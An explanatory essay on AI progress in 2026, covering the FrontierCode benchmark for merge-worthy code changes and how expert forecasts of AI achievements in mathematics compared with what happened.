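A program can behave correctly and still be hard to maintain. Suppose a project has a function that checks for leap years, and an agent writes a second one because it did not notice the first. Both give the right answers, so every test passes. But if somebody later changes the first function to handle the Julian calendar, the second will still use the modern rules, and the program will treat 1500 as a leap year in one place but not in another.

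The maintainers of a project, who decide which changes to merge into it, look for problems like this. METR found that they would reject many of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark based on whether maintainers would merge a change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They recruited more than 20 experienced developers, who wrote tasks for projects they maintain and each spent over 40 hours per task.

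The model gets a short description of the change and the project's general rules on style and testing. The developer who wrote the task lists the faults that would make them reject a change, which Cognition calls blockers, and weights the other qualities they want. A change with any blocker scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Cognition applies the criteria with tests, written marking schemes and other automatic checks, so the score is an estimate of what the maintainer would decide.

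The criteria cover things that behavioural tests normally miss, such as whether the model reused existing code, kept to its task, followed the project's conventions and wrote tests that can catch bugs. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) puts more weight on thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the model should find and fix both. A test based only on the user's report would pass a model that fixed only the reported bug.

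Version 2.0 also has larger tasks from more projects, and 43% more blockers. The table shows how four models did on it and on the previous version.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The share of its changes without blockers must be at least 49.1%, and is probably higher, because a change with a blocker earns nothing and an acceptable change earns at most 100%. For example, if a model attempts three tasks, and one change has a blocker while the other two earn 80% and 70%, its score is 50%, although maintainers would accept two of the three changes.

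Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it trains SWE-2. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which Cognition published when it launched the model in September, placed SWE-2 within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on the older version of the benchmark. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scores little more than half as much as Opus 5.5, so Cognition evidently did not design the new version to favor its own model. The drop is also a reason for caution about any single version, since models that seem nearly equal on one set of tasks can be far apart on a broader and stricter set.

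### Keeping a program alive

FrontierCode grades one change at a time, so it can't show whether a program is still easy to work on after agents have made a thousand changes. Carlini's compiler suggests that it may not be, since the agents could no longer add features without breaking existing ones. Maintainability would therefore matter even if people never touched the code again.

Sumner planned for this by asking for a literal translation, close enough to the Zig that anyone who understood the old code would understand the new. The team intends to gradually turn it into more natural Rust. He says the two versions feel very similar to work on, but he and his colleagues knew the original well. Having a newcomer repair the Rust version would be a better test.

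The Bun port had also been in use only briefly when Sumner published his account, less than eight weeks after he added it to Bun's main code. At that point, the new version was available to most users only as a preview. Some faults appear only when a user does something rare, and an attacker may need months to find a security hole. Carlini, who used to look for such holes professionally, wrote that he was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had "never personally verified".

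A more convincing demonstration would follow a program for at least a year after its release. The developers would publish every fault and security hole that users reported, how long each took to fix, how often a fix broke something else, and how much of the work people had to do. For a rewrite, they would also publish the same records for the old program's last year, so that the two could be compared fairly. Bun's 19 new faults, for example, look quite good compared with a program that had 128 known bugs, though they would look bad compared with a perfect one.

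## What experts expected, and what happened

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and another would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Both took about four decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. A program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from the 1930s, in 1996, but nothing comparable followed in mathematics for many years. Forecasters in the past decade mostly expected AI to solve famous problems much later than it did.

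### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the last two surveys, which had 738 and 2,778 participants. About 15% of the people who received an invitation in 2023 replied, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

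Participants estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year, if it chose to try. Three of the tasks resemble the tests in earlier sections:

- **Payment website:** given a set of specifications, build a website from scratch that can take payments securely, "without more input from humans".
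- **Publishable theorems:** "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that today's top mathematics journals would publish, and also come up with the theorems to prove.
- **Long-unsolved problem:** given a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, solve one without more human input.

The first and third were new in 2023. About 250 people answered for each task. Half the participants estimated how many years it would take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half estimated the chance of success within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

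Suppose three people are almost certain that a task will become feasible in 5, 20 and 100 years. The average of their probability curves reaches one third after 5 years and passes one half at 20, whereas the average of their dates is nearly 42 years. Averaging the curves therefore counts someone who answers "never" as one sceptic, without pushing the date back indefinitely.

The participants gave AI at least an even chance of building the payment website by 2028. They expected six tasks to take more than ten years, including both mathematical ones. The paper's text gives no 50% date for either, but its chart seems to list the milestones in order of date. The chart puts publishable theorems just before the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the long-unsolved problem just after it. That point had a 50% date of 2047.

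That order looks odd but is not strictly a contradiction, because a machine could outdo every mathematician and still fail at problems that people had not solved either. Participants were more clearly inconsistent when they expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but in every *occupation* only by 2116, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Such distant dates are very rough, and the answers also depended on the form of the question. For the every-task milestone, those given fixed periods gave a 50% date 34 years away, and those given fixed probabilities gave one 17 years away.

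Even so, the forecast for the unsolved problem was far too late. In May 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture in a single attempt. For those who require a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes result in September would count, although OpenAI's staff redirected the agents during that run.

AI has met only part of the milestone for publishable theorems. Gowers would have recommended the unit distance proof to a leading journal, but Erdős posed the question, and the milestone requires a machine to come up with its own theorems. AI could probably build the payment website before the predicted date, since agents were writing much larger programs by early 2026. Participants had expected at least two decades between the website and the unsolved problem, but AI became capable of both at around the same time.

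### A panel on the Millennium Prize problems

The Forecasting Research Institute asks more precise questions of a smaller and more carefully chosen group. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys a separate group of 60 "superforecasters", so called because they were accurate on earlier questions, mostly about world politics.

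The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

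Under the question's terms, the AI's help counted as substantial only if five specialists would call it original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI. A solution counted only once the Clay Mathematics Institute had recognised it, after the two-year wait that its rules require.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the study, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He had several reasons for caution:

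- The two-year rule made recognition by 2027 almost impossible.
- The problems had been around for roughly a century on average, and mathematicians had solved only one of the seven.
- They seemed to demand deep thought over very long periods, so scores on mathematical benchmarks might not be a good guide.

Mayland went above the median mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or hype. He also expected very powerful AI by 2040, and knew that tasks people find extremely hard can be easy for machines. He suspected that other panellists had either missed Hassabis's remark or given more weight to the institute's rules.

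The panel was also too cautious about the FrontierMath problems with known answers. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers by 2030, but GPT-6 Astra has already reached 98% on the harder fourth tier. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament had similarly underestimated AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal in 2035 and the median AI expert in 2030, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

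### Software and the pace of change

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about METR's time horizons, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the forecasts for 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

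The panel expected exponential growth but did not expect it to speed up, so its figure is close to what the long-run trend implied. If the 80% horizon had grown as fast as the 50% horizon did up to 2025, it would have reached about 3.7 hours by the end of 2026. At the faster rate in the latest reports, it would reach about 7.6 hours.

The median expert also expected AI to reach a time horizon of 8 hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. GPT-6 Astra may already be close. The earlier time-horizon formula converts its 50% horizon of about 40 hours to an 80% horizon of 10 hours if *k* is 1, or about 7 hours if *k* is 0.8.

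The panel expected artificial general intelligence to arrive much later. It was defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that it existed. Assuming that this happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

### One person's forecasts for one year

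Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who has written about underestimating AI, made ten forecasts in January 2026. In each of five fields, she chose one task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. She scored the forecasts early, as of 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Verdict in August | Task with a 20% chance | Verdict in August |
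|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Planning events | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
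| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a named classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra judged that AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and roughly on schedule in event planning and video. Several AI systems had scored full marks at the Olympiad. It was less clear whether AI could write the research paper by itself, because some readers doubted that it could explain its results well enough. Cotra thought AI could probably manage every step of a birthday party, but she found no public example of it doing so. She expected she would have heard about it if AI had planned a whole wedding.

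Cotra's probabilities implied that about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones would be done by the end of December. By mid-August the totals were roughly three and one, so as a set the forecasts were only a little too cautious. Ten forecasts are too few to say much more, and Cotra relied heavily on two AI models to score them. She also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI.

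### Daniel Litt's bet

Litt, the number theorist who later checked the unit distance proof for OpenAI, gave unusually exact forecasts and explained publicly why they failed. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, that by March 2030 AI would still be unable to produce number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI would have to work without detailed mathematical guidance, on a budget of $100,000 a paper, and Litt would judge the result. Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, so Litt would break even on average if Besiroglu had a 25% chance of winning.

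Litt still thought 25% was about right, or a little low, when he spoke to Epoch AI about its new benchmark of open problems. He gave the Riemann hypothesis a 15% chance of a proof within ten years, and predicted that AI would not solve any Millennium Prize problem autonomously in that time. He said models could apply known techniques, but he had not seen them invent one, introduce an interesting definition or work on anything that takes a person six months. He also knew that after André Weil proved a related theorem in the 1940s, mathematicians had wrongly expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to follow soon.

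By February 2026 Litt expected to lose the bet. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he wrote that he had misjudged even the models that already existed. In April, traders on the prediction market about the bet put Besiroglu's chance of winning at 63%. Litt conceded in August, after OpenAI released its ten results. He told Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that AI had not yet met the terms but that he expected it to do so very soon.

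He said he had made two mistakes. He had thought that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. He had also expected the models to need more of the skills that people use. They had so much knowledge that they could manage without some of these skills, and they acquired others faster than he had expected.

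Litt had thought it quite possible for AI to produce *Annals*-level papers without solving any Millennium Prize problems. About a month after he conceded, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Spread evenly, a 15% chance over ten years is about 1.6% a year. Alpöge guided the Riemann proof, so it does not contradict Litt's forecast about autonomous AI, but the Navier–Stokes solution probably does, since OpenAI reports that its staff supplied no mathematical ideas.

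In *A beginning for mathematics*, published five days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Litt (2026) recalled that three years earlier AI could not reliably add two numbers. He found it hard to imagine the trend continuing for another year, but expected that it would.

### Tao, Aaronson and moving the goalposts

Tao had warned people not to read too much into the first AI solutions of Erdős problems. In September he told Bumiller (2026), in *Why One of the World’s Greatest Mathematicians Is on a ‘War Footing’*, that he was "numb to what would have been jaw-dropping events" a year earlier. The slides for his October lecture, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), describe a shift from an era of scarce proofs to one of abundant proofs. But he also says most frontier problems are still unsolved, even after people have applied huge amounts of computing to them.

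In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even cautious computer scientists would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium Prize problems. He now writes that "the wild prophecies have come true". He objects to people who respond to each success by naming a new test and promising to reconsider when AI passes that one.

The objection is fair when somebody sets a test in advance and discounts it only after a machine passes. Litt's case is different because he still expected to win his bet when he told Epoch AI that it was a "very poor proxy" for whether AI would surpass mathematicians in general. A person can accept that a machine passed a test and still conclude that the test measured less than they had hoped.

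### Reactions to the October release

Two days after OpenAI released its 372 results, Proofs and Prompts began publishing short signed reactions from mathematicians. The writers chose to take part, so their reactions may not be typical, but many wrote about problems in their own fields and were well placed to judge how important those problems were.

Xiaolei Wu looked first at the section on group theory, the study of symmetry, and found that it contained almost all the major open problems in the field. Wu had repeatedly tried and failed to solve one of them with ChatGPT, and had not expected such a day for about another year. Roman Sauer recognised his own favourite technique in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He concluded that mathematicians should not retreat to whatever they currently consider human strengths.

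The release had much less effect on some other fields. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that it had made "barely a dent" in the main problems of the Langlands program, a network of conjectures that connects number theory with other parts of mathematics. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) still calls the release a watershed, though he found the papers "atrociously written" and some of them wrong. He argues that even solving every problem in the program would not "solve" number theory, any more than the periodic table solved chemistry.

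Henry Wilton cared about at least thirteen of the solved problems but did not welcome the solutions. He argued that open problems give mathematicians long-term goals and a measure of progress, and that OpenAI had used up many of them at once without naming authors or submitting the papers to journals. Henry Bradford worried that students, who need years of practice before they can contribute, might no longer have a reason to put in that time. Nicholas Williams expected mathematicians to keep the work of understanding results and choosing good conjectures, but was sad that solving problems no longer set them apart.

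*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling September's announcement "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", another comparison with chess. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman argues that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, when they could be deciding what they want to happen.

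### Forecasts that came close

Hassabis's estimate of a year and a half pointed to the middle of 2026. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution that September, so he was only a few months out, although another company solved the problem first. *Beyond the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) reprints a passage from April 2026 in which the former mathematician David Bessis imagined an AI lab spending billions of dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and producing a two-million-line Lean proof within a year. The real proof arrived seven months later and was more than eight times as long. It came from Alpöge working with Claude, rather than from the secret team Bessis had imagined.

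On a smaller matter, Litt was also right that many problems stay open mainly because few people have time for them, and that AI can supply a lot of time. He told Epoch AI that mathematicians would certainly construct a polynomial with the symmetry group M₂₃ if the United States spent a substantial part of its mathematics budget on the problem. People working with AI solved it in 2026.

A few accurate dates do not show that bold forecasters are generally better than cautious ones. Simon and Newell were just as bold about mathematics and were wrong by decades. Some forecasts from the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, may also have been too early. Participants in later surveys gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks from that survey.

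### Why so many forecasts were late

Bad luck does not fully explain the forecasting errors, since Litt himself says that he misjudged the models, and the survey's date was off by more than twenty years. Still, a forecast of 20% or 25% is not necessarily a mistake if the event happens, because about one in five or one in four such events should. The many late forecasts are also not independent evidence, because a single unexpected improvement in AI's reasoning could have upset the forecasts for the Olympiad, the *Annals* bet and the Millennium Prize problems together.

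The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to predict recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which a solution to Navier–Stokes cannot receive before late 2028. If a panellist thought that a solution found by the end of 2028 had a 70% chance of recognition by the end of 2030, a forecast of 20.4% would imply about a 29% chance that AI would find one in time. That is higher, but still unlikely. By contrast, the wording of the AI Impacts survey should have led participants to give earlier dates, because they could ignore whether a laboratory would want to spend millions of dollars on a mathematical problem.

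Experts' reliance on the past explains more of the gap between what they expected and what happened. Mayland looked at how long the Millennium Prize problems had lasted, Litt recalled what followed Weil's theorem, and the panel's forecast for software was close to METR's old trend. These are sensible starting points, but the first two describe how fast people solve problems. They are little guide to what a machine can do when it works on thousands of problems at once.

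Tao gives another reason why AI advanced faster in mathematics than in other work. Besides being easy to check, a proof needs no laboratory or contact with the physical world, and much of the literature is digital. Developers can therefore train and test models on mathematics more easily than on most other tasks, and AI companies chose to invest heavily in it. Planning a wedding has none of these advantages. The planner has to deal with real caterers and guests, the couple may disagree about what a good result is, and nobody can repeat the day thousands of times to find out what works.

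This explanation fits Cotra's results well, but forecasters already knew in 2023 that computers could check proofs. Many of them seem to have ranked tasks by how hard they are for people. In the AI Impacts survey, participants expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant many years before AI could solve a famous open problem. Folding laundry is much easier for people, but the difficulty of a task for a machine may depend more on how easily an answer can be checked than on how few people could have found it.

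If so, the speed of progress in mathematics is a poor guide to the panel's 2050 date for AI that can outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation. The acceleration in software suggests that date may also be far too late. But many of those occupations include work that is closer to planning a wedding than to proving a theorem, and AI progressed on that kind of work about as fast as expected.
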